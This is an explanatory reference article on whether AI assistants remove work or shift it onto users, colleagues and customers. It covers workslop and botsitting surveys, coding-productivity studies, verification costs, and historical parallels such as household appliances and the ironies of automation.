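# When AI Assistants Move Work onto Users Instead of Removing It

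## What it means to move work rather than remove it

AI assistants are programs, mostly based on large language models, that draft text, write code, answer questions and carry out office tasks on request. People usually judge them by the quality and speed of their output, but output that looks finished may still need considerable human effort before anyone can use it. Moved work is effort that a task still needs after an AI system has handled it, and that now falls to someone else or to another time. Removed work is effort nobody has to make any more. A single use of an assistant can produce both.

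*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a paper on measuring the time AI saves, uses a thought experiment to distinguish moving work from removing it. Two analysts each have to write a one-page brief with figures from three companies' filings. The job takes 90 minutes by hand, and both analysts get a draft from the same model. One checks the draft against the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in 6 minutes. Lijo asks which analyst saved more time.

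Measured by time alone, the second analyst saved more, 84 minutes against 56. Lijo calls this the stopwatch view and argues instead for a ledger view, which follows the work until someone uses it and counts errors as well as minutes. Both analysts were spared the same 56 minutes. The second saved a further 28 by skipping checks and corrections that the brief still needed, and handed over two escaped defects, meaning errors still in the work when it goes into use. The office still comes out ahead if a colleague spots both wrong figures and corrects them in five minutes, but not if a client makes an investment based on them. The example is invented, so it is not evidence of how often either outcome occurs.

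### The human parts of an assisted task

Someone has to specify an AI-assisted task, wait for the output, check it, repair whatever fails the check, and answer for the result.

Specifying means telling the system what to produce by writing the prompt, supplying the files and stating the constraints. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026), a theoretical paper, sorts tasks by how novel they are and how far their output can be checked automatically. A routine bug fix has little novelty and is easy to check, and it takes roughly the same human effort whatever its size. A standard report needs little specifying, but a person has to read it to check it. Frontier research and product strategy need a lot of both specifying and human checking. Liang argues that people would still have to specify the task even if automatic checking were perfect, because a test can reject a wrong answer without supplying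 the right one.

The professionals in *Configuration Work* (2025), a study of language models in use, found prompting a chore and rarely took care over it until something went wrong. One liked to add a line telling the model that the task was very important, but admitted it was hard to know whether the line helped.

Waiting takes up a person's time only when they cannot do something else meanwhile. The wait for a chat reply is short, but AI agents, which work through many steps on their own, can run for much longer, and the person may watch, steer and approve along the way. This oversight is different from checking, which means finding out whether the finished output is right and fit for use.

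Repair means correcting, re-prompting or redoing an output that failed a check, and it usually leads to another check. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) presents an economic model of how firms divide jobs between people and AI, in which the worker prompts and verifies repeatedly until an attempt succeeds. If one round takes *t* minutes of the worker's time and succeeds with probability *q*, the expected time is *t*/*q*. A ten-minute round that works half the time takes twenty minutes on average, and one that works 80% of the time takes twelve and a half. In the same model, a fully automated step takes zero direct human time because nobody verifies it. A firm can string several of these steps together and have a person verify once at the end, which saves time but lowers the chance that the whole run succeeds. Zero is a fair figure for the automated step but would be a poor estimate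 for the whole task, because the person at the end of the chain still has work to do.

Whoever answers for a result must explain or fix whatever turns out to be wrong with it. This responsibility takes no time when all goes well, so measurements of time spent don't capture it. *How to Craft the Right Language AI Policy For Your Research Group* (2026) recommends that whoever deploys an AI tool take full ownership of verifying its output. According to the same guidance, a group that celebrates AI productivity without deciding who verifies "simply shifts visible labor into invisible domains".

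Counting only the time until the output appears leaves out checking it, repairing it and answering for it. GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, gives an idea of how much this omits. OpenAI said in 2025 that frontier models could complete the tasks roughly 100 times faster than industry experts. According to figures Lijo takes from the GDPval paper, an expert needs 404 minutes to do a task by hand, while GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, needed about four and a half. But an expert also needs 109 minutes to review the output, if the graders' time is a fair guide, which reduces the speedup to at most 3.6 times. If the expert redoes every failed draft from scratch, the speedup falls to between 1.12 and 1.39 times.

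Net time saved is the time a task takes without AI minus all the human time it takes with AI, including specifying, waiting, checking and repairing. The lower GDPval estimate is a saving of about 44 minutes out of 404, without subtracting the time to write the prompt. Today's models are much better than GPT-5 and would fail less often, but the 109 minutes of review would remain as long as an expert checks every output at the same pace.

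### Where the work goes

Moved work can go to the user, to someone downstream of the user, or to a later date.

The first analyst, as the user, took on the checking. So does a doctor who uses an AI scribe, software that records a medical visit and drafts the clinical note for the doctor to review and sign. Users' work often changes from writing to reading. The assistants in *Configuration Work* sped up writing but "multiplied the work of reading", and past a certain point prompting and evaluation took more time than they were worth.

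The people who receive AI output often didn't ask for AI to be involved. In software, the recipient is frequently a maintainer, who decides which changes to merge into a project. If a programmer submits a pull request (a proposed code change) without checking the AI's code, the maintainer has to check it. Office workers report a similar problem. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 respondents (18.9%) described AI as moving work downstream, though this figure doesn't measure how many hours they lost. When senders skipped review or editing, recipients had to verify claims, sift through needless text or redo the work. One respondent hated getting AI-generated documents with a note asking the reader to verify them, because "it's as if they're subcontracting the work to ME!"

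Work can also move to customers. Companies that automate customer service often track deflection, the number of customer contacts that never reach a human agent. A contact counts as deflected whether or not the chatbot solved the problem, so a customer who gave up and spent the evening working out the answer alone counts the same as one who got help.

Work moves to a later date when an escaped defect surfaces after the task has officially ended. The time it then takes up, or the harm it does, is its downstream cost. This often falls on someone who had no part in the original task, but it can also fall on the user, as when a programmer accepts code without understanding it and has to debug it a month later. The second analyst's wrong figures may well create work for another person at a later date.

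### Moved work and new work

Some of the work that appears when people use AI is new rather than moved. Work has been moved if the old result now depends on it. For example, if an office uses AI to draft a monthly report it has always produced, reviewing the draft is moved work. Using the hours saved to write a second report that nobody had time for before is new work, and may be well worth doing.

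Surveys and payroll data do not always distinguish between work that AI removes and work that it moves onto users. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) studied workers in Denmark and found employers adding tasks in content generation, AI oversight and AI integration. According to RFBerlin's summary of the study, one in five users takes on entirely new AI tasks in workplaces that support the tools, and nearly one in five saves more than an hour per day of use. Yet two years after the launch of ChatGPT, the study found no effect on earnings or recorded hours and could rule out effects larger than 2%. Hours could have stayed flat because checking AI output used up the time saved, or because people spent that time on other useful work or longer breaks. The study compared changes over time between groups. It was not a randomized trial, which assigns people or tasks by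 chance to AI or no AI so that researchers can attribute the difference to the AI.

The paid labour behind training data is different from work moved onto users. To build the product, developers pay people to label examples or rate a model's answers before the user's task exists, so this work is not left over from a task that an assistant appeared to finish. The workers' conditions raise serious but separate questions.

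### Older accounts of the same shift

Household appliances are the best-documented precedent. Ruth Schwartz Cowan's *More Work for Mother* (1983), a history of American housework, concludes that "modern labor-saving devices eliminated drudgery, not labor." By its account, a housewife in 1950 produced alone what a housewife in 1850 needed a staff of three or four to produce.

*Less Work For Mother?*, her essay for the magazine Invention & Technology, reports that laundry took an average of 5.8 hours a week in 1925 and 6.2 in 1964. Two changes explain these figures. Many households, including some very poor ones, had paid a laundress or a commercial laundry, and the electric washer moved that work to the housewife. Other households had never had such help, and for them the machine raised the standard of cleanliness. Teenagers began to change their underwear every day instead of every weekend,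 and by the 1980s the average housewife was washing about ten times as much laundry by weight as her mother had. The first change moved work and the second mostly created new work, but a time diary records both as hours of laundry. The essay also gives an example of work that disappeared. Vaccines and antibiotics ended the weeks and months of nursing sick children at home, because they prevented or shortened many of the illnesses.

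The philosopher and social critic Ivan Illich, in his essay *Shadow-Work* (1980), defined shadow work as the unpaid work that an industrial society demands as a complement to producing goods and services. His examples include most housework, shopping, commuting and cramming for exams. He distinguished it from subsistence work, by which a household provides for itself, and from badly paid wage labour. The term fits only some of the work that AI moves. A bank customer who struggles with a chatbot is doing shadow work in Illich's sense, but a salaried analyst who checks a draft is not, because that work is paid.

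In *Digital Economy's Growing Time Tax*, the economist Diane Coyle (2024) describes how companies use digital technology to hand customers tasks that employees used to do. She calls the self-checkout till "a shift from paid labor to unpaid work by customers", though she grants that it may also shorten the queue. Part of her complaint is that national accounts leave out unpaid time, so the statistics include the company's saving but not the customer's effort. She proposes a companion to GDP, "GDP-H", to cover the unpaid economy.

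Frey's New York Times guest essay *This Is Why You're Drowning in Busywork* (2026) extends the argument to people who use AI as their own accountant, lawyer or repairman. He reports real benefits. One family, for example, used Anthropic's assistant Claude to find errors in a hospital bill and cut it from $195,000 to under $33,000. But he points out that an expert tells the client what to ask, whereas a chatbot answers the question it gets. The customer has therefore taken over the specifying, as described above.

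*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is about operators in automated industrial plants, with some examples from flight decks. Bainbridge observed that designers who try to eliminate the operator still leave them an arbitrary collection of tasks the designers "cannot think how to automate". These tasks include monitoring the automatic system, which people do badly because even a motivated person cannot keep watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Operators must also take over when the system fails, using skills that have faded from disuse. Bainbridge also cited a 1980 study in which computer aid made performance worse, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload.

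*Ironies of Generative AI* (2024) applies Bainbridge's argument to tools such as the coding assistant Copilot. User feedback and usability studies suggest that such tools sometimes lower productivity. The argument fits closely but not perfectly, because a plant operator has to keep up with a process in real time, while someone reading a draft can stop, look things up and take as long as the stakes warrant.

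Three views of today's assistants draw on this history differently. The first is that assistants mostly move work, so much of the time they appear to save goes into specifying, checking and repair, or into extra work for someone else. The second is that the savings are real even after checking, because reviewing a good draft takes less time than producing the work by hand. The third is that checking is properly the user's job, and the danger is that users skip it and pass on the errors. The disagreement is over how long checking and repair take compared with the time the draft saved, whether better models shorten them, how much of the extra work falls on people whose time nobody recorded, and whether users who ought to check actually do.

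## The view that AI assistants mostly move work

People who hold this view agree that AI assistants write quickly, but argue that AI has done much less to speed up specifying what is needed, checking the output and fixing it. That work often falls to someone other than the person who saved time on the writing.

### Why judging work is still expensive

Before AI, a long and well-organized report was some evidence that its author had thought about the subject, because such reports took time to write. The economists Fahn and Li describe length, polish and coherence as imperfect but informative signals of effort. A chatbot can produce all three in seconds whether or not the content is sound, so readers have to read a report closely to know if it is any good.

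AI makes careless work easier to produce in bulk. Entrepreneur's *AI-Generated Workslop Is a $9 Million Productivity Problem, Say Stanford Researchers* quotes Jeff Hancock, a Stanford communication professor, who said that sloppy work used to take at least a little effort, but now he can "generate a lot of useless or unproductive content very easily".

The number of people who can judge AI output has not grown as fast as the output. Catalini and colleagues, whose research MIT Sloan summarizes, describe human verification as scarce because it depends on people's time and experience. A Microsoft employee quoted in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* noticed the same thing at work, where "the bottleneck has shifted from generating to verifying".

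Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* argues that wherever someone is accountable for the outcome, as in law, medicine or regulated finance, a person must check the AI's draft. Checking uses up part of the time saved, a loss the essay calls a verification tax. The essay also cites a field study in which an AI assistant raised customer support productivity by about 14%, so the tax does not always cancel the gain.

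Recipients could also use AI for the checking. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026), which proposes a framework for using AI in research, warns that "repeated model agreement does not constitute independent evidence". A second model may make the same mistakes as the first, and someone still has to decide whether to believe it. These are reasons not to rely on AI review alone, but it could still catch many errors and leave people less to do.

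### Who bears the cost

The preprint *AI Debt* (2026) sets out the argument about recipients most fully. Its title adapts "technical debt", programmers' term for shortcuts that save time now but create more work later. AI debt is the obligation to fix AI output that someone produced faster than they validated it. It has a principal, an interest rate, a debtor and a burden bearer, who is often not the debtor.

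The analyst in Lijo's thought experiment who skipped 28 minutes of checking and corrections fits this scheme. The skipped work is the principal. If a colleague builds a forecast on the two wrong figures, the forecast will need fixing too, and that extra work is the interest. Because the colleague has to do both, the analyst lacks the reason to be careful that people have when they must repay their own loans.

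*AI Debt* lists judges, teachers, managers, clients and administrative staff among the people left with the extra work. Like Lijo's ledger view, it calls for measuring AI's benefits across the whole workflow. *Managing Verification Debt* describes the same transfer in academic publishing. Authors who submit unchecked work leave the checking to peer reviewers, who cannot realistically reconstruct every AI-assisted analysis or trace every source. Software maintainers make similar complaints about AI-written code.

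This can happen even if nobody is lazy or gullible. Suppose checking a draft takes half an hour, one draft in four contains a serious error, and each error takes up four hours of colleagues' time. Each half-hour check then saves the firm an hour on average. But a worker who loses nothing when an error surfaces saves half an hour by skipping the check.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) analyses this kind of conflict mathematically. In its model, a rational worker decides whether to delegate a task to AI and how much effort to put into verifying the result, while the institution judges the outcome by its own standards. Very small differences in how well workers can verify may lead to sharply different behaviour. AI makes some workers more valuable to the institution, while others delegate too much and check too little, even if AI has improved the basic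 success rate. The model shows that rational workers can leave others with work they should have done themselves, but it does not estimate how often this happens.

### Work that stays with the user

Users also take on work themselves to get usable output. *Configuration Work* followed eight final-year Master's students in Paris for seven months while they did internships, consulting projects or research. The researchers held 30 hours of group meetings and collected more than 600 of the students' conversations with language models.

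The students had to break their work into pieces that a model could handle. Alice, a law student, found that the model mishandled a task she thought of as a single step unless she took it through the task bit by bit. In a factory, managers or engineers usually decide how to divide up the work, but each student had to do this alone. Camille, also in law, found that errors were harder to spot because ChatGPT sounded like a lawyer.

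The students coped partly by choosing tasks that were easy to check, such as writing code that either runs or doesn't. They also appreciated that ChatGPT saved them time on routine jobs, and after six months most relied on it and said they would miss it. A study of eight students at an elite university who used models from 2024 and early 2025 can show what this extra work consists of, but not how much of it a typical worker does today.

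Teachers reported similar problems. Selwyn, Ljungqvist and Sonesson interviewed 57 teachers at eight schools in Sweden and Australia for *When the prompting stops*. Mishra writes in *The Hidden Cost of AI in Schools* that all of them had used generative AI and felt confident about using it in future, so their difficulties were not simply those of beginners. They amended, rewrote and sometimes replaced what the tools produced. One teacher got general lesson plans that needed a lot of changes because the tool had no information about the students or the school.

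In EducationHQ's *Teachers spend ‘ironic’ amount of time re-working AI material*, teachers describe output that became more generic and flat each time they prompted again. Mishra, an education scholar, worries most about new teachers. Experienced teachers repair bad material, which makes the tools look better than they are, while novices may not notice that anything is wrong. A novice could therefore report a bigger time saving than an expert and teach a worse lesson. *Fixing teachers’ problems?* (Ljungqvist, Sonesson and Selwyn, 2026) has since examined the often hidden work of fixing AI output as a form of repair and maintenance.

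Glean, a company that sells a workplace AI platform, surveyed 6,000 full-time digital workers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Glean's *The hidden work of making AI usable* reports that they spent an average of 6.4 hours a week on what the company calls botsitting, including 2.3 hours supplying context, 2.2 hours supervising output and 1.7 hours debugging mistakes. AI sessions needed substantial rework or a complete restart 36% of the time. Workers also said that AI saved them about 11 hours a week, and Glean accepts that some botsitting is responsible use.

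Boston Consulting Group asked 11,749 workers in 14 markets how AI had changed their jobs. In BCG's *AI at Work* (2026), 52% agreed that it had increased the time they spent reviewing and correcting AI output, and 25% disagreed. This is weak support for the view, because almost anyone who reviews AI output would agree. They spent no time reviewing it before they used AI, so any reviewing is an increase. That reviewing could still replace a much larger amount of writing. In the same survey, 52% of regular users said they saved at least eight hours a week.

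A second BCG figure also needs careful reading because BCG describes it in two ways. In a press release, BCG (2026) states that 47% of respondents spend more time managing and directing AI than doing the work itself. In a chart in the survey report, it describes the same 47% as people whose roles have shifted toward managing and directing AI. A role can shift in that direction without the person spending most of the day managing AI.

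### Workslop

The best-known evidence on recipients concerns workslop, AI-generated content that looks like good work but lacks the substance to move a task forward. BetterUp, a coaching company, and Stanford's Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 full-time US desk workers in August and September 2025. According to BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop*, 40% had received workslop in the past month, and they spent an average of 1 hour 56 minutes dealing with each incident. Respondents estimated that workslop made up 15.4% of the work they received.

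Fortune (2025) reports that just under half of low-quality AI-generated work passed between colleagues at the same level, while 18% of respondents received it from people who reported to them and 16% from managers. Since 53% of employees admitted sending some, many people probably both create extra work for others and receive it. Among recipients, 42% saw the senders as less trustworthy, and 32% did not want to work with them again.

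*Workslop*, a preprint on a representative survey of 962 US desk workers, reports similar figures. Of those surveyed, 38% had received workslop, and they spent about 3.4 hours a month dealing with it. People were more likely to send it if their organizations encouraged AI use, or if they trusted AI highly but had little say over using it.

A survey at JetBrains, which makes tools for software developers, allows a rough comparison of AI's benefits to users with the burden on their colleagues. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, found that 55% of the 299 employees who answered the question had handled coworkers' material they suspected was AI-generated, which took them a mean of 1.6 hours a week. Team leads were more likely to have done so than other staff (73% against 50%), but reported no greater benefit from AI. This supports the claim that AI benefits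 some people while making extra work for others.

But the same survey counts against the stronger claim that AI mostly moves work. Technical staff who used coding agents reported saving a median of 10 hours in the past week, several times what the average recipient lost to colleagues' AI material. The two figures cover different groups, and one is a median while the other is a mean, so they cannot be used to calculate an exact net saving. Still, recipients would have to be losing far more time than reported to cancel the savings, unless the savings are exaggerated.

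### The $9 million estimate

BetterUp calculated that workslop costs a firm with 10,000 employees about $9 million a year. The researchers used the time people reported losing and their self-reported salaries to arrive at $186 a month for each affected employee. With 40% of the workforce affected, the sum is:

10,000 × 0.40 × $186 × 12 = $8.93 million

BetterUp describes the $186 as both the cost of each incident and a monthly cost. It makes more sense as the cost of a month's incidents. If a single incident of 1 hour 56 minutes cost $186, the average worker would cost about $96 an hour, or $200,000 a year. Spread over the 3.4 hours a month in the *Workslop* preprint, $186 comes to $55 an hour.

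The larger problem is that $9 million is a gross cost. It includes all the time recipients spent on a bad piece of work, even the time they would have spent had a person written it. Alex Liebscher, a senior research scientist at BetterUp, later told Jacobs, a journalist writing for the accountancy body ACCA, that employees spend nearly two hours on each instance, "about 20 minutes more than if the sender hadn't used AI". They would have spent the other 96 minutes or so on the work anyway.

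Only the extra 20 minutes is a cost of using AI. If everything else in BetterUp's estimate stays the same, this reference calculates that the annual cost falls to $8.93 million × 20/116, or about $1.5 million. That is about $13 a month for each of the firm's 10,000 employees.

That lower figure could be too low. The 20 minutes applies to work that someone would have sent with or without AI. If AI also leads people to send documents they would not otherwise have written, as Hancock's remark suggests, each one takes the full 116 minutes of a recipient's time. These surveys didn't measure what share of documents are of this kind, so the last row below assumes a quarter.

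| What counts as a cost of AI | Minutes per incident | Yearly cost, 10,000 employees |
|---|---|---|
| All time spent on workslop (BetterUp's method) | 116 | $8.9 million |
| Only the extra time compared with work done without AI | 20 | $1.5 million |
| The extra time, if a quarter of incidents would not have happened without AI | 44 | $3.4 million |

None of these figures is net of the time the sender saved. If AI saves the sender half an hour on a memo but one reader spends an extra 20 minutes on it, the firm saves ten minutes overall. If five readers each spend an extra 20 minutes, the firm loses 70 minutes. The argument that AI mostly moves work is therefore strongest for documents with many readers, and weak for a draft that one colleague reads once.

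BetterUp's $9 million figure includes time that people would have spent without AI, so it cannot serve as a minimum for the cost AI adds. BetterUp calls it "a floor, not a ceiling" because it leaves out damaged relationships, staff turnover and lost trust, and those harms may be real.

Glean's published figures are compatible with AI saving workers almost no time and with it saving them more than a full working day a week. By this reference's own calculations, subtracting 6.4 hours of botsitting from the 11 hours saved leaves 4.6 hours a week. Glean also reports that botsitting takes up 37% of workers' AI time and that learning tools and building agents takes up 27%, which implies another 4.7 hours. Subtracting that too leaves roughly nothing. But if workers had already allowed for checking and fixing when they estimated their savings, the right figure is still 11 hours and both subtractions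 count the same time twice. The figures may also describe different groups, since People Matters' *Botsitting and botshitting* attributes the 11 hours to users who say AI makes them more productive.

### What the surveys cannot show

The companies behind the largest surveys sell remedies for the problems they found. BetterUp blames poor leadership and employees' attitudes to AI, and offers coaching. Glean, whose largest category of botsitting is supplying missing context, sells a platform that connects AI to a company's information. BCG concludes that firms should redesign their workflows, which is work consultants do. Selling these remedies gave the companies a reason to publicize the work AI adds without subtracting the work it saves, which makes the problem look larger. This incentive doesn't make their numbers false, and both BetterUp and Glean worked with university researchers.

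Recipients often have to guess whether a colleague used AI, so some will blame it for a bad memo that a person wrote or miss its part in a good one. Asking about workslop also limits the answers to bad experiences. If AI helped a colleague write a clearer document that saved its readers ten minutes, the $9 million figure doesn't include that saving. It also leaves out errors that nobody noticed, which may cost more than the ones people caught.

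People also don't necessarily know how much time AI saves them. Agarwal and colleagues cite a randomized trial in which developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they were faster. If office workers misjudge their time in the same way, the savings reported to Glean, BCG and JetBrains are too high, and moved work could account for more of those savings than the workers realize.

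## The view that the savings outlast the checking

People who hold this view accept that someone has to specify, check and repair AI output. They argue that this usually takes less time than doing the work by hand, that people would abandon the tools if it didn't, and that newer models leave less to correct.

### Why checking can cost less than doing

A reader can notice a clumsy paragraph in seconds, and a programmer can run a quick test on code that would have taken an hour to write. In GDPval, experts took about 27% as long to review an output as to do the task themselves.

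Whether that pays depends on how often the AI succeeds. Suppose a task takes *T* minutes by hand, and specifying it and checking the result take *c* minutes. If the AI succeeds with probability *p* and the person redoes every failure from scratch, the expected human time is *c* + (1 − *p*)*T*. The person therefore saves time on average whenever

*pT* > *c*

For GDPval, leaving aside the time to write the prompt, the model saves time only if it succeeds on more than 27% of tasks. Better models raise the success rate, *p*, and a user who can fix a failed draft instead of starting again saves time at an even lower rate. But some work, such as a search for every relevant court case, is hard to check without repeating it. The checking time, *c*, is then close to *T*, the time to do the task without the model, so even an accurate model saves little.

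One argument for this view relies on people's choices. Users notice when they have to prompt and make repairs, so someone who kept losing time would go back to working by hand. Instead, agent use at OpenAI is growing very fast. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* measures researchers' use by its value at the prices outside customers pay. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that between November 2025 and June 2026, median use among active users rose 56-fold in research and 13-fold in the legal department.

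OpenAI's staff work for a company that sells these agents, so their enthusiasm may not be typical. Also, continued use is evidence only that a tool benefits the person using it. The analyst who handed over an unchecked brief after six minutes would have good reason to use AI again.

### The early trials

In spring 2022, 95 professional programmers tried to write an HTTP server, a program that answers requests for web pages. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports that those with GitHub's Copilot finished 55.8% faster. *Dear Diary* (2024), a later trial of coding tools, reports that the share who completed the task in that experiment did not differ significantly between the groups. The exercise was short and self-contained, and nobody had to maintain the code afterwards.

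*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, found that the most repeated productivity figure in the literature it reviewed came from this one exercise. Every later study of a broader population found a smaller gain. In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), a randomized trial at one company, developers with AI were about 21% faster.

*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, by Noy and Zhang, is the best-known early trial of writing with AI. In early 2023 they asked 453 professionals, including marketers, consultants and managers, to write press releases, short reports and delicate emails. Half could use ChatGPT for the second of two tasks. Those without it took 27 minutes on average, and access to ChatGPT cut that by 11 minutes. Graders from the same occupations, who did not know who had used ChatGPT,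 rated the work of the group with access 18% higher.

The participants did little checking. A third of those with access said they submitted ChatGPT's first output unedited. Those who reported editing were active for an average of 3.3 minutes after pasting in the text, and longer editing did not lead to better grades. The tasks did not require precise facts, so the experiment could not measure how long verifying them takes. But fact-checking would have had to take 11 minutes per document to cancel the average time saving. Noy and Zhang expected fact-checking to reduce the benefit in real jobs but not eliminate it.

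Two months later, 42% of the people given ChatGPT had used it at work in the past week, compared with 27% of the others. About a third of non-users said it wasn't useful in their job, mostly because it lacked knowledge specific to their company or customers.

### Evidence from 2026

METR, a research organization that measures what AI models can do, surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked respondents in three ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. One question was how many months they would have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as last month's. An accurate answer already accounts for the respondent's own checking and repair, because those hours were part of the month.

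METR also used one of these questions to ask about other years. The median respondent estimated a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. These estimates fit the claim that newer models need less correction, though people may also have learned to use them better.

Several facts suggest the answers are too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond. METR's staff, who know its research on how people misjudge AI's benefits, reported the smallest gains. METR also examined seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see public work by two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated. In METR's early 2025 experiment, programmers overestimated AI's effect on their time by an average of 40 percentage points. An error of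 that size would account for all of a 1.4-fold gain, but not a twofold one.

Amy Deng of METR relied on transcripts instead of memories, collecting 5,305 from January 2026 in which seven METR technical staff worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. She used GPT-5 to estimate, from condensed versions, how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. To measure the savings, she divided these estimates by the time the staff had spent. The ratio ranged from about 1.5 to 13, depending on the person.

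Deng's method accounts for repair better than for checking. She told GPT-5 to give no credit for failed work, for setting up agents or for fixing trivial bugs the agent had introduced. The time staff spent on these tasks still counted, which lowered the ratio. But she counted a ten-minute period as working time only if the person typed a message during it. Someone who read the agent's code for half an hour without typing a message might appear to have spent no time on it.

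GPT-5's estimates were usually within a factor of two or three of human ones in a test on 34 samples, and most were higher. The ratio also covers only the work people chose to do with Claude Code. Deng gives the example of a researcher who codes four times as fast for half the day and spends the other half in meetings, for an overall gain of 2.5 times. She calls her figures a soft upper bound on the true gain.

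The person with the highest ratio averaged more than 2 agents running at once, while most of the others averaged between 1 and 1.5. Running several agents gives people something to do while they wait, but Deng could not establish that it caused the higher savings.

Epoch AI, a research group, applied a similar method to finished code. It studied 41 core contributors to the public repository for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three AI models estimated how long one experienced engineer would need to reproduce each merged pull request without AI. Epoch took the middle estimate and added up each contributor's estimated hours for each day.

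| Period | Contributor-days | Share with at least 24 hours' worth of unaided work |
|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | 101 | 2.0% |
| July to September 2025 | 422 | 0.7% |
| October to December 2025 | 578 | 1.0% |
| January to March 2026 | 913 | 5.1% |
| April to mid-June 2026 | 844 | 8.2% |

The rise from 2% to 8% in a year has a weak starting point, since 2% of 101 days is only two days. The increase from about 1% in the second half of 2025 is better evidence. The project had also accepted all of this code, and accepted code is a better measure than raw output. The exact percentages are uncertain because, on a typical pull request, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest.

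OpenAI's figures show its researchers' agents finishing a larger share of delegated tasks without help. In October 2026 the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so better models may not explain the whole increase.

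By the formula above, a researcher who delegates a three-hour task with a 46% chance of success can spend up to 83 minutes specifying and checking it before the expected saving disappears. At March's success rate, the limit was 41 minutes. The researcher has to check because an average success rate doesn't show which tasks succeeded. Success rates also differ widely between kinds of work. Agents succeeded unaided 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code to run and serve models.

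A task that an agent can't finish alone may need only a little help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. Overseeing those tasks took some of the researchers' time, but OpenAI did not say how much.

### Work that people would not otherwise have done

The main objection to these estimates is task substitution, which means that people take on different work because AI has made it faster. Suppose a scientist uses AI to build a dashboard in one hour that would have taken 40 hours by hand. The estimated saving is 39 hours. But if the dashboard is worth only two hours of her time, she would never have built it without AI, and her real gain is one hour. The time a task would have taken by hand is therefore an upper limit on the time AI saved.

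METR (2026) distinguishes between the speedup on a person's old tasks, the speedup on the tasks they choose once they have AI, and the increase in the value of their work. In METR's example, an engineer spends four hours a day writing documents and four hours writing four pull requests. AI then doubles the speed of writing pull requests, so the engineer produces eight a day instead of four. The old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, a speedup of 33%. The new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, a speedup of 50%.

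The gain in value lies between the two, depending on how well extra pull requests can substitute for extra documents. In METR's example, value equals the square root of the number of documents times the number of pull requests. The gap widens quickly if AI cuts the time for a pull request from five hours to one.

| Measure of gain | Pull requests twice as fast | Pull requests five times as fast |
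|---|---|---|
| Time saved on the old tasks | 33% | 67% |
| Value of the work | 41% | 124% |
| Time saved on the new tasks | 50% | 200% |

METR's ranking assumes that people know how much AI speeds up each task and divide their time accordingly. If they misjudge the speedup, the order can change.

Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, show that the overstatement has no limit. If AI cuts the time for one kind of task from *t*₀ to *t*₁, and a person used to do *x*₀ of them and now does *x*₁, then under simplifying assumptions

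(*t*₀ − *t*₁)*x*₀ ≤ gain in value ≤ (*t*₀ − *t*₁)*x*₁

The scientist had built no dashboards before, so *x*₀ is zero and her gain could be anywhere from zero to 39 hours. Cunningham and Whitfill call such work "Cadillac tasks". One of them began building personal apps once a model could produce a working one on the first try. This felt like a huge increase in productivity, but he had built almost none before, which suggests the apps had never been worth much to him.

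Work that would not have been done without AI appears to be common. Deng cites an internal Anthropic survey in which it made up 27% of Claude-assisted work. One METR staff member judged that three and a half of eight sampled pull requests were work of this kind, and these accounted for about 47% of the estimated time all eight would have taken without AI. If that work had no value, the saving on the eight pull requests would shrink by nearly half.

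Substitution also affects estimates for the whole economy. In 2025, Tamkin and McCrory estimated from the time saved on tasks people had brought to Claude that it raises productivity by about 17%. METR thinks this is probably too high, because Claude may speed up those tasks more than other work in the same category.

Even so, work that was not worth doing before may be worth doing now. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* argues that a business can now fix a process that used to demand too much specialist time. OpenAI profits when customers find more uses for its models, but METR's example supports the general point, since the engineer gains more from writing extra pull requests than from finishing a day's old workload early. The early trials also largely avoid the objection, because the experimenters chose the tasks, and most of Noy and Zhang's participants had done similar writing before.

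The objection therefore lowers the estimate of the gains but doesn't show that they are zero. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is sceptical of a fourfold productivity gain among Anthropic's staff, but still offers a low-confidence guess that AI speeds up their labour by about 1.55 times.

### Other people's time

METR surveyed the people who used AI, not the colleagues who received their work, and Deng's transcripts cover only the user's side. Epoch told its models to leave out code review delays and did not measure how long reviewers spent. An engineer who merges three days' worth of code in one day may give a reviewer three days' worth to read. OpenAI's success rates do not include colleagues' time either, although researchers it interviewed complained about "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half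 of tasks* (2026).

The missing time would have to be large to cancel the gains people report. Someone who becomes 1.4 times as productive does 56 hours' worth of unaided work in a 40-hour week. To cancel that gain, other people would have to lose 16 hours a week to that person's output, far more than the 1.6 hours the average recipient in the JetBrains survey reported. But if the person is really only 1.1 times as productive, a loss of four hours would cancel the gain, and one person's output may take up the time of several colleagues.

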